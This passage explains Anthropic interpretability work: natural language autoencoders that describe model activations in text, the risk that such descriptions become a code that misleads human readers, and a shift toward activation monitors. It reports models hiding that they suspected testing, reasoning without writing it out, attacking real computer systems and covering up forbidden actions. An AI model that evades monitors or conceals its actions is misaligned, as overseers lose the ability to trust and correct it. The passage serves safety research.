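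Anthropic's newer tools also rely less on individual neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the long list of learned features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns a residual stream vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

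Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Information that the text leaves out ends up in the reconstruction error, as with a sparse autoencoder. The two copies could also come to use certain wordings as a code, so a description that misleads a human reader might still produce a good reconstruction of the vector.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand fully how models work, but now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail.

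Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what a model writes. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.
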